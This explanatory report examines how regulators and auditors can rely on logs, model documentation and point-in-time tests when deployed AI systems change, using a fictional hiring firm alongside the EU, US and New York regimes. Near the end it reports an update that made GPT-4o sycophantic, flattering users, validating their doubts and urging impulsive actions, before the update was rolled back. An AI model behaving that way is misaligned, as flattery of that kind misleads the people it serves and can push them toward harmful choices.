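# Using logs, model documentation and point-in-time tests to audit AI systems that change

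## What an audit needs and what the three kinds of record offer

In an audit of an AI system, someone other than its maker or operator examines whether a stated claim about the system meets a stated criterion. Employers use AI systems to sort job applications, banks to answer customers' questions, and clinics to draft visit notes. The regulators, auditors and courts who later have to judge one of these systems seldom saw it at work, so they rely on records, mostly of three kinds: logs of what the system did, documents that describe it, and tests run on a particular date. How much they can conclude from these records depends on how fully the records captured the system's workings and how much the system has changed since.

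### Claim, criterion, evidence, opinion

Accountants defined what an audit needs long before anyone wanted to audit AI. The *2009 Auditing Handbook A005 Glossary* (2009), which covers international auditing terms, defines an "assurance engagement", the broader category that includes audits, as one in which a practitioner expresses a conclusion about the measurement of some subject matter against criteria, in order to raise other people's confidence in the result. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, lists five things every such engagement must have: a relationship between three parties (the practitioner, the party responsible for the information, and the intended users of the report), an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report.

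An AI audit has the same parts. The claim might be that a screening system treats women and men alike. The criterion puts that claim in a form an outsider can check, such as a requirement that the system advance women at a rate at least four fifths of the rate for men. The evidence is whatever the auditor gathers that bears on the criterion. The opinion is the auditor's written conclusion, including what the auditor is sure of and how sure.

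The choice of criterion alone can determine an audit's verdict. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scored how likely US defendants were to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positives, or how often it wrongly marked people as high risk. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning roughly that people with the same score reoffended at the same rate in each group. Both sides could be right about the numbers and still disagree about whether the tool was fair, because they judged fairness by different criteria.

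Papers also differ on how much an audit should cover. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) treats an audit as a measurement of a system's output against a normative standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has the auditor examine an organisation's activities, records and technologies as well as its claims. One well-run test can be the whole audit on the narrower view, but is only one of several pieces of evidence on the broader one.

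One of ICAEW's conditions is that the subject matter must be identifiable and capable of consistent evaluation against the criteria. An AI system that people keep altering may not meet this condition, whereas a set of accounts for last year easily does.

### A hiring example and four questions

Consider a fictional firm that scores job applicants with a hosted language model, a text-handling AI that runs on its provider's computers and that the firm calls by name over the internet. On 1 March an outside auditor tests the system for bias, and it passes. In May the provider changes how it serves the model, under the same name. On 10 June the firm edits its prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with every application. All the while the system keeps a memory of recruiters' comments on past candidates, which it consults when it scores new ones. The firm rejects an applicant on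 20 August, and the applicant complains. In November a regulator asks the firm four questions:

1. Did the system meet the bias criterion on 1 March?
2. Does it meet the criterion now?
3. What happened to this application on 20 August?
4. Why did the applicant get that score?

The answers can differ. A system may pass in March and fail in November, or the reverse. A criterion about rates applies to applicants as a group, so whether a system meets it doesn't show whether the system handled a particular application well. Finding out what happened in a particular case requires reconstruction, which means establishing from records what the system received, did and was authorised to do.

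"Why" is harder to define because it has at least two meanings. It may refer to the input, instruction or remembered comment that changed the score, or to the model's internal state, meaning its weights (the numbers learned in training) and the values it computes while producing an output. A recruiter's explanation to the applicant might not answer the question in either sense.

### Logs, cards and snapshot tests

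An output log is a stored record of a system's inputs and outputs, usually with times and identifiers. For the rejected applicant, the firm's log might hold a single line:

```
20 Aug 10:42:07 | request 7731 | model M-1 | application 5512, vacancy 88 | score 41: do not advance
```

A trace also records the steps in between, such as tool calls, retrieved documents, approvals and written reasoning. It can hold a great deal. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research tool for auditing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with the help of other software. The tool logs the system prompt, the complete context before each call to the model, every tool call, and each memory that the agent selects or modifies. It also keeps two model names for every run, the one the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because a requested name may not correspond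 to a stable model underneath. A much smaller trace of the rejection could read:

```
10:42:01 | load scoring prompt, edition of 10 June
10:42:02 | search memory: 3 comments, incl. "long career gaps rarely work out"
10:42:03 | fetch description of vacancy 88
10:42:04 | call model: requested M-1, provider reports M-1
10:42:07 | score 41; written reasoning: "little recent experience"
10:55:30 | recruiter approves rejection
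```

Documents about the system come from the people who built it. A model card is a short document in which a developer states a model's intended uses, test results and limits. AI laboratories publish a longer form, the system card, and some developers compile a fuller technical file for customers or regulators. A card for the fictional model might run:

> M-1, January. Intended uses: summarising, sorting and scoring text. Do not use for employment decisions without human review. Agreement with human graders on English-language CVs: 91%. Limits: we ran no tests on CVs in other languages; scores may shift with the wording of the prompt.

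*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls such documents curated and static. They typically summarise a model at one release, and developers often compile them by hand from internal notes and dashboards.

A snapshot test examines a system's behaviour on one date, and people then rely on the result for a later period. For the firm's audit, suppose the auditor submitted each of 1,000 CVs twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and changed nothing else. The system advanced 500 of them under men's names and 460 under women's, a ratio of 460/500, or 0.92, which is above the criterion of 0.80. Facchini ran real tests like this on venture investing. Language models read a fixed start-up pitch and decided whether and how much to invest, while the founder's name and university varied. The test date matters because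 people continue to rely on the result. Facchini notes that under New York City's rules on hiring tools, a bias audit's result serves as evidence for up to a year.

### How a deployed system changes

The model is one component of a deployed system. The system's configuration is everything besides the weights that determines how it behaves in use: prompt, settings, filters, tools, data sources and serving software. Many systems also have stored state, such as memory entries and conversation history, which they carry from one run to the next outside the weights. The model, the configuration, the stored state and the world in which the system works can all change.

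- New weights arrive when a developer retrains a model, or when a provider retires it and points the old name at a successor. Replacing, redirecting or retiring the model behind a name is product drift, in Facchini's terms.
- A provider can alter the serving software, the safety filters or the default settings while the name still stands for the same model. Facchini calls this version drift. The provider's change in May is a case of it.
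- The firm that deploys the model edits prompts and filters of its own, as the hiring firm did on 10 June. In a bank-chatbot scenario that Ojewale and colleagues work through, investigators of a customer's complaint have to find out which prompt templates and settings were active at the time, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix.
- Tools and data sources move too. The same chatbot looks up current rates and eligibility rules in the bank's product catalogue, so its answers can change whenever the catalogue does. New tools can also extend what a system is able to do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, give the example of Big Sleep, a Google system that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.
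- Memory grows with use, often with no one deciding on any particular entry. In the hiring example the recruiters are, in effect, rewriting part of the system's instructions whenever they comment on a candidate.
- Users and surroundings can change while the system itself stands still. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) imagines a model that learned from disability claims made before the pandemic and then meets cases of long COVID. Or a firm may turn a tool for screening engineers on candidates for executive posts, a misuse that *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests the logs should capture.

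Most deployed language models do not update their weights during use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes how developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, then repeat the cycle for a later version. A chatbot that recalls a user's name has looked it up in stored text without changing its weights. One reason for the freeze is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns new tasks tends to get worse at old ones. In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use, and in June 2026 Goemans and colleagues still described the current generation as "largely static". So most of the changes an auditor meets come from the other items on the list, and none of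 the known changes in the hiring example changed the weights.

There are some borderline exceptions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes coding assistants, retrains its Composer model from live use. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text), turns users' reactions into a training signal, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version and, if the results are good enough, puts it into service. Composer still comes in separate, tested versions, but an auditor who took a week could end up several dozen versions behind.

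Continual learning, in which the weights change as the model serves users, would remove even those separate versions. It is the extreme case for an auditor because so much of the documentation refers to one set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what a released model accumulates, including a benchmark report, a review by hired attackers, integration tests and perhaps an external sign-off. It argues that the main obstacle to letting the model keep learning is the loss of certification rather than computing time. Wilf-Townsend points out that if each user's copy learned separately, there would be at least as many models as users.

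### The critics' three premises, and the reply

The case against relying on these records is easier to follow with a little notation. Write an output as

$$y = f(x;\ \theta,\ c,\ s,\ r)$$

where $x$ is the input, $\theta$ the weights, $c$ the configuration, $s$ the stored state, and $r$ the random draws with which a language model usually picks its next word. Critics say that audits from records take three things for granted about these terms.

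The first is persistence, which means that the system the auditor examined still exists under the same name, with $\theta$ and $c$ unchanged and any growth in $s$ too small in its effect to matter. Facchini explicitly states this as an assumption behind every audit result. Facchini adds that it mostly holds where an organisation builds and runs its own system, because that organisation decides when the system changes. The hiring firm did not decide when its system changed in May.

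Completeness is the premise that the record holds everything that determined the output. *Transfiver* (2026), which proposes an AI system whose state people can inspect and edit, makes this exact for $s$ by requiring the saved state to include every persistent variable that arises from the interaction and can affect the distribution of future outputs. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, describes the usual shortfall, in which nobody recorded where memory entries came from and which of them the system used, so an auditor can inspect only the memory's present contents. In November the firm can open its file of recruiters' comments, but the file has grown since August.

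The last premise is repeatability, meaning that someone can run the system again. Replay means running the same system on the recorded inputs to see whether it gives the same output. *Transfiver* describes how to do this by saving the weights and the state, restoring them in a fresh process, and giving the restored system the same next input. If the randomness $r$ is also matched, the restored system should reach the same next state and give the same output. Under a weaker standard, $r$ need not match, and only the distribution of outputs over many runs must be the same.

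The premises can fail separately. A firm may have a perfect record of a model that its provider has since switched off, or a model that never changed and no record of its inputs. Different questions also depend on different premises. If the March test is the only evidence, an answer about November relies on persistence. Reconstructing what happened on 20 August relies on completeness. Explaining why it happened relies on repeatability, at least where the method is to change one thing, such as the remark about career gaps, and see whether the score changes. The question about 1 March relies on none of the three, provided the test was sound and its report records what was tested.

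*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies similar assumptions in older rules for trading software. The assumptions are that the logic of a decision is written down, that the system's state is the firm's own book, which staff reconcile every day, and that a validated version does the same thing on the same inputs until a controlled change replaces it. According to the paper, none of the three holds for agents built on language models.

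Defenders of the records accept much of this but blame how the records are kept. Ojewale and colleagues observe that organisations often cannot say which version was live when something went wrong, because the information is scattered across configuration files and email threads or was never captured. They propose an audit trail that links each technical change to the person who approved it and treats prompts, search indexes, tools and safety policies as versioned assets. The trail should also be tamper-evident, so that anyone can detect a later alteration. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that ordinary logs differ from evidence in purpose, because engineers write them to find bugs, and that adding a compliance tag to a log stream does not make it evidence.

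On this view, an auditor does not need to see inside the model. *The AI Audit Trail*, from ISACA, the association of information-systems auditors, calls only for a record of how a sensitive output was produced: who or what made the request, which data the system used and with what permission, which safeguards were in force, and which model, configuration and data were active at the time. *Auditable Agents* (2026) acknowledges the gap but describes closing it as a feasible engineering task, and reports that investigators can partly reconstruct what was done and who was responsible even when logs fail.

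The two camps overlap. Facchini, who states the critics' persistence premise most plainly, also wants a version record attached to every model response. The camps disagree about how much such a record would help. A defender would say that if the provider had marked its May change on each response, the firm would have known to test again, and the regulator could have determined whether the August score came before or after the change. A critic can answthat the record would not show how the change affected the 0.92 measured in March, or restore the old serving software for anyone who wants to run the application again.

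## Which rules apply and when a change calls for a new assessment

Whether the hiring firm had to test again after its provider's change in May depends on where the firm hires and which changes require review under the law there. Lawmakers and regulators have tried four main approaches: requiring a new test at a fixed interval, requiring a new assessment after a material change (one important enough to put the old result in doubt), approving a plan of changes in advance, and requiring continuous monitoring. Many laws combine these approaches, and each leaves an auditor with a different record to work from.

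### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless the tool has had a bias audit. The audit must date from within the year before the employer uses the tool, according to *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a presentation by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Employers must also tell candidates about the tool. DCWP has enforced these requirements since 5 July 2023.

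The record consists of published statistics on how candidates of each sex and racial group fare. *Null Compliance* (2024) prefers the term "disparate impact audit" to the law's "bias audit" because the audits measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender, so a tool that rejected most applicants over fifty could still pass.

The main attraction of a fixed interval is that a date is easy to check, but a date is a poor guide to whether the result still holds. The hiring firm's audit of 1 March would cover its use of the system until the end of the following February, despite the provider's change in May and the new prompt in June. A regulator who looked in November would find a valid audit with a ratio of 0.92, measured on a configuration the firm had stopped using five months earlier.

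Even the easy check has gone badly. The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Part of the reason, according to the Comptroller's newsletter (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), is that DCWP had trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law or simply doesn't use such a tool. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also lists inconsistent handling of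 complaints and inadequate reviews of the audits themselves. DCWP has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### Material change under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, whether a system needs a new assessment depends on how it has changed. The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. These include AI for recruitment and other uses listed in Annex III, and AI in products, such as medical devices, that already fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I.

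These rules do not apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Whether the high-risk rules apply to an older hiring tool will therefore depend on whether a change to it is significant.

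Once these rules apply, the Act requires two records that matter to an auditor. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or puts its name to it, must write technical documentation before release, keep it up to date and hold it for ten years. This documentation covers the system's design, its versions, changes over its life, and dated and signed test reports. The system must also log events automatically, partly to help identify risks and substantial modifications later. Providers and users must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

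In the hiring example, those periods would cover only some of the relevant logs. The firm would have to keep its log of the 20 August rejection until the following February, so the regulator could see it in November. But by the end of September, the firm could have deleted the logs of the applications it scored in March. The regulator would then have the test report without the logs of ordinary decisions that might show whether the system behaved the same way outside the test.

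Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider must show that it meets the legal requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment. Among the systems in Annex III, outside bodies assess only biometric ones, so the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own product. A "substantial modification" makes a system legally new and requires a new assessment. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a change counts as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

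Under the compliance half of that definition, a firm can't know whether a new prompt has affected compliance on bias until it tests for bias, and that test is much of the assessment it hoped to avoid repeating. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* covers more, including any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under that wording, the firm would need a new assessment whenever a change could plausibly harm compliance, which could be nearly every time it changed a language model's prompt.

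Schnurr tries the definition on a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the first assessment anticipated none of this, it probably amounts to a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

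- The retailer uses the same tool for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the model each time on the latest twelve months of applications, and performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the settings screen that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one, and accuracy changes markedly.

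The last of these is close to what happened to the hiring firm in May, except that the firm's provider kept the model's name. Schnurr says the answer depends on what the first assessment anticipated. Schnurr's list of technical changes that could alter a system's risks also includes new tools, new data sources, reconfigured filters and revised system prompts "that unlock new capabilities". The firm's edit of 10 June might or might not qualify as such a change.

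Who makes the change also matters. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version and takes on a provider's duties. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose language model also becomes a provider, because it has given the model a high-risk purpose. The fictional hiring firm is in this position, so it can't leave the assessment to the company whose model it rents, even though that company made the change in May.

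The Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, companies preparing for the Act complain that the definition is vague and leaves them uncertain. Schnurr suggests lists of changes that do and don't count, modeled on existing EU guidance for medical software, and notes that under general product law, a manufacturer whose product has changed need not repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect. That could save a lot of testing for a conventional machine, but it would help less with a language model, where one edited sentence in the prompt can affect every score.

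### Changes approved in advance

If a provider knows what it is going to change, it can ask for permission for all the changes at once. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. In its guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device and its plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

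Suppose a company sells software that detects a heart condition from an electrocardiogram. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the software on recordings from new hospitals, but to sell a new version only if it misses no more cases than the last one on a fixed set of test recordings. An auditor can then check whether the plan allowed a given change, whether the company ran the test and whether the new version passed. This is a better record than most auditors of AI get, because the plan set the criterion before anyone knew the result.

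The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning in use. Under Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them at the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The hiring firm's growing file of recruiters' comments might qualify, since it alters how the system scores people without anyone releasing a new version. The firm would have had to foresee this and set limits, for example by promising to measure the ratio every month and clear the memory if the ratio fell below 0.85. Under the American scheme, the FDA reads the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the provider of a hiring tool judges its own plan.

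Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one spares them later reassessments but weakens the record, because a plan that permits "periodic retraining and optimisation" gives an auditor almost nothing to check a change against.

Plans can also miss the effects of a change on other systems, which Schnurr illustrates with a hospital that links four AI systems from different vendors. System A scores patients' risk before surgery. Another system uses that score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The vendor of System A recalibrates it under a declared plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores now mean something different from the ones the other vendors used to test their systems, so the ward alarm may get worse even though nobody has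 changed it and every vendor's file could be in order.

### Continuous monitoring

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, under a written plan, whether or not anyone has noticed a change. The amending regulation of July 2026 replaced the intended compulsory template with a voluntary one, so that providers could tailor their plans, and requires the Commission to publish it, along with guidance, by 2 September 2027. The record should be a series of measurements over time, although what providers measure, and how often, will vary between plans.

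US bank regulators have used this approach for longer. Banks use statistical models to set credit limits and estimate losses, and for fifteen years the main guidance on managing these models was a letter called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

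Under SR 26-2, a bank generally validates a model before first use. It then compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes, watches for deterioration as customers and markets change, and adjusts or rebuilds the model if performance strays too far. The guidance also describes an inventory of models, adequate documentation and "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. How often to revalidate depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. This process gives an auditor many records, including the comparison with actual outcomes, which neither a yearly bias audit nor a vendor's document provides.

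A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, the systems that change most, from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to work out suitable controls from their own risk management practices. The guidance therefore covers a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not a customer-service chatbot built on a language model. Davis Polk reports that the agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future".

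The guidance is also not enforceable, even for the models it covers. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for failing to follow it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from badly managed models. An auditor can use SR 26-2 as a criterion if both sides agree to it, but a departure from it is not a rule violation.

The four approaches would treat the same events in the hiring example differently. The table assumes that each approach applies to the firm in turn.

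| Event | Yearly test | Reassessment after material change | Plan approved in advance | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider changes how it serves the model, May | No new test until next March | New assessment if the firm learns of the change and judges that it affects compliance | No review if the plan allows for such changes; otherwise a fresh decision | A shift in scores may reveal the change |
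| Firm edits its prompt, 10 June | No new test until next March | New assessment if the edit affects compliance or purpose | No review if the plan lists prompt edits and the new version passes its test | Staff can compare scores before and after |
| Memory of recruiters' comments grows | No new test until next March | No single event to assess | No review while results stay inside the plan's limits | A slow trend may appear |
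| A year passes and nothing changes | New test | Nothing | Nothing | Measurement continues |

Monitoring is the only approach here that can detect an unannounced change, so it seems the strongest. But scores can shift because different people applied, and an average can stay level while individual decisions change. An alert is a reason for the firm to investigate, and someone still has to decide whether the findings justify a new assessment.

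### Rules for frontier models

Rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, apply to the developer and mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. They affect the hiring firm only indirectly, through the model it rents. They also rely more than the other rules do on the developer's own view of what has changed.

In the EU, developers can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a developer that signs the code and puts a model with "systemic risk" on the market must write a Model Report that describes the model's capabilities and gives detailed evaluation results. It must update the report when capabilities change materially, for instance because the model has gained tools or now uses more computing power to answer.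 The developer must reassess once it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety justification has been "materially undermined".

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, combines scheduled duties with triggers that the company chooses. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year and publish any material revision within 30 days. They must also report on new frontier models before deploying them and send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from using models internally. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, has nearly identical provisions.

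Other states have added outside auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access and on retaining and publishing the results. California has passed two laws on auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene groups that will write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register and bars anyone unregistered from offering AI audits. Virginia has so far ordered a study of how to license auditors.

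At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a White House accord in September 2026 that contained no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the dates came in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. An audit needs a criterion, so it is odd that the auditor may be in place a month before the minimum standards are.

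### Who decides that a change is material

Unless assessments are scheduled by date, the company that made a change usually decides whether it is big enough to matter. Kwon and Casper argue that this lets small changes add up without a review. They imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February, while connecting it to new tools and tasks. By March it may be able to do much more than it could in January. If each step is immaterial under the company's own criteria, the company does not have to disclose the changes until the next quarterly summary.

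The hiring firm's bias ratio makes the arithmetic plain. Let $m_0$ be the ratio at the last full assessment, 0.92, and $m_k$ the ratio after $k$ further changes. Suppose that the firm reviews any change that moves the ratio by more than 0.03 from where it stood just before:

$$|m_k - m_{k-1}| > 0.03$$

If each edit to the prompt lowers the ratio by 0.02, no edit ever triggers a review. After seven edits the ratio is $0.92 - 7 \times 0.02 = 0.78$, and the system fails the criterion of 0.80. If the firm instead compares each version with the one it last assessed,

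$$|m_k - m_0| > 0.03$$

the second edit triggers a review, at a ratio of 0.88.

The European texts do not require a company to use the weaker comparison. The AI Act's definition refers back to the first conformity assessment, and the code of practice to the developer's earlier safety justification, so both can be read as counting accumulated change. But either comparison requires the company to know $m_k$, which means running the test after every edit. A company that judges an edit immaterial by reading it will probably consider only that edit.

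Kwon and Casper focus mainly on internal deployment, where a developer uses a system inside its own organisation, for example to write code or help design the next model. Such systems often have weaker safeguards and wider access than public ones, and they can change without being tied to a release date. One assessed system can also split into several variants that then change separately. When a public product goes wrong, users complain and researchers investigate, but outsiders get no such warning about an internal system, so a regulator may not know that there is anything to ask about.

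According to Kwon and Casper, the rules cover these systems unevenly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The EU code requires detailed Model Reports only for models on the market, although a model may count as on the market once the developer builds it into a system for its own use. A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code and model weights, but officials would first need to know which company to ask.

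There is still a reasonable case for leaving the judgement with companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting SB 53 into practice, points out that frontier developers hold much of the technical expertise. AI also changes so fast that a rule written too early may lock in a bad policy. The report proposes letting companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. SR 26-2 rests on the related idea that a similar model can carry different risks at two banks, which makes it hard to write one list of material changes for both.

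A strict trigger for reassessment also has drawbacks. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of general-purpose AI into providers of high-risk systems, which would conflict with the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. If every edit required a full assessment, a firm that found a flaw in its prompt would have a reason not to fix it. Cursor changes its coding model too often to wait for an outside review of every version.

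These are good reasons to let companies make the first judgement, but weaker reasons to leave it unchecked, and current laws do least well at checking. Kwon and Casper find that SB 53 and the RAISE Act give regulators summaries of companies' risk assessments, but not the underlying evaluation data or any independent means of verifying them. Yearly audits like those in Illinois could fill some of this gap, but only if the auditor can see the changes that the company decided not to report.

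A company could make that possible at modest cost by logging every change, along with any test result and, for changes it considers immaterial, the reason. It would also set its threshold in advance and measure changes from the last full assessment. An auditor could then apply the company's own criterion to the whole series of changes. At the hiring firm, such a log would include the prompt edit of 10 June, but it would include the May change only if the provider had told the firm about it.

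## Establishing which version of the system was running

The hiring firm's log lists M-1 as the model behind the 20 August rejection, and a log from the 1 March bias test would list the same name. That name identifies at most the model's weights, which none of the known changes affected. Before an auditor can apply the March result to the August decision, someone has to work out what else was running in the system on each date.

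In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) say that the claim under audit must concern "an identified system, model, or component". They drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from the research literature and presented them to 128 practitioners. The practitioners' comments led to one more requirement, which covers external components and supply-chain dependencies. A rented language model is such a dependency, and it is often the hardest part of a system to identify.

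### Names and inventories

Providers offer customers aliases, which are names they may redirect to newer models, and pinned versions, which are names they say will keep pointing to the same model. A pinned name often contains a date, as in gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An auditor should ask for a pinned version, since the provider has at least promised not to switch the model behind it. But a pinned name does not rule out version drift, such as the provider's change in May. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that users have no practical way to check that a served model has stayed the same.

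The firm therefore needs an inventory of the whole system, with dates. For the two days that matter, it might look like this:

| Item | 1 March | 20 August | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name requested | M-1 | M-1 | No |
| Model name in the response | Nobody saved it | M-1 | Unknown |
| Access route | Provider's own service, since January | Same | No |
| Provider's serving software | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | **Yes, in May, but the firm can't tell** |
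| Settings | Randomness 0.2, since 10 January | Same | No |
| Prompt | Edition of 20 January | Edition of 10 June | **Yes** |
| Filter | Removes photos and birth dates, since 20 January | Same | No |
| Tools | Memory search, vacancy lookup, since 20 January | Same | No |
| Data source | Vacancy list as of 1 March | Vacancy list as of 20 August, including vacancy 88 | **Yes** |
| Memory | 212 comments, newest 28 February | 655 comments, newest 19 August | **Yes** |

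The firm can fill in most of this from its own files if it has kept them properly, but only the provider can fill in the row for serving software. The firm can recover the August state of the memory only if every comment has a date and nobody has edited or deleted any since, so a dated copy would be safer. It can keep the prompt's text with a hash, a short code computed from that text, and write the hash into every log entry. Changing even one character of the prompt changes the hash.

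A table with one column per date also assumes that everyone got the same system on that date, which isn't always true.

### Changes under an unchanged name

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT service, made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had retrained the model, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which changed its weights. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new model, and the new model with a corrective prompt.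 During the rollouts, two users could get different versions at the same moment.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024, and a user's log that recorded only the model's name would not show which version was running. A system card would not have helped much either, because OpenAI publishes cards for big launches and had expected this update to be fairly subtle. It did not announce the update in advance, and it concedes that its release notes contained too little about the changes. The company's own tests before release looked good, although some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off.

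Anthropic's trouble a few months later lay in its servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that degraded its Claude models in August and early September 2025:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a longer-context version that was not yet out. After a routine load-balancing change on 29 August the share grew, and it reached 16% in the worst hour.
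- From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing the next token exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration.

Users noticed the degradation before Anthropic did. They began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. A customer's output log would have contained the stray Thai characters but would not have shown which requests were misrouted, because only the provider could see which server had answered. A model card would not have helped either,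 because the model itself was fine. The rate of misrouting also varied greatly by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

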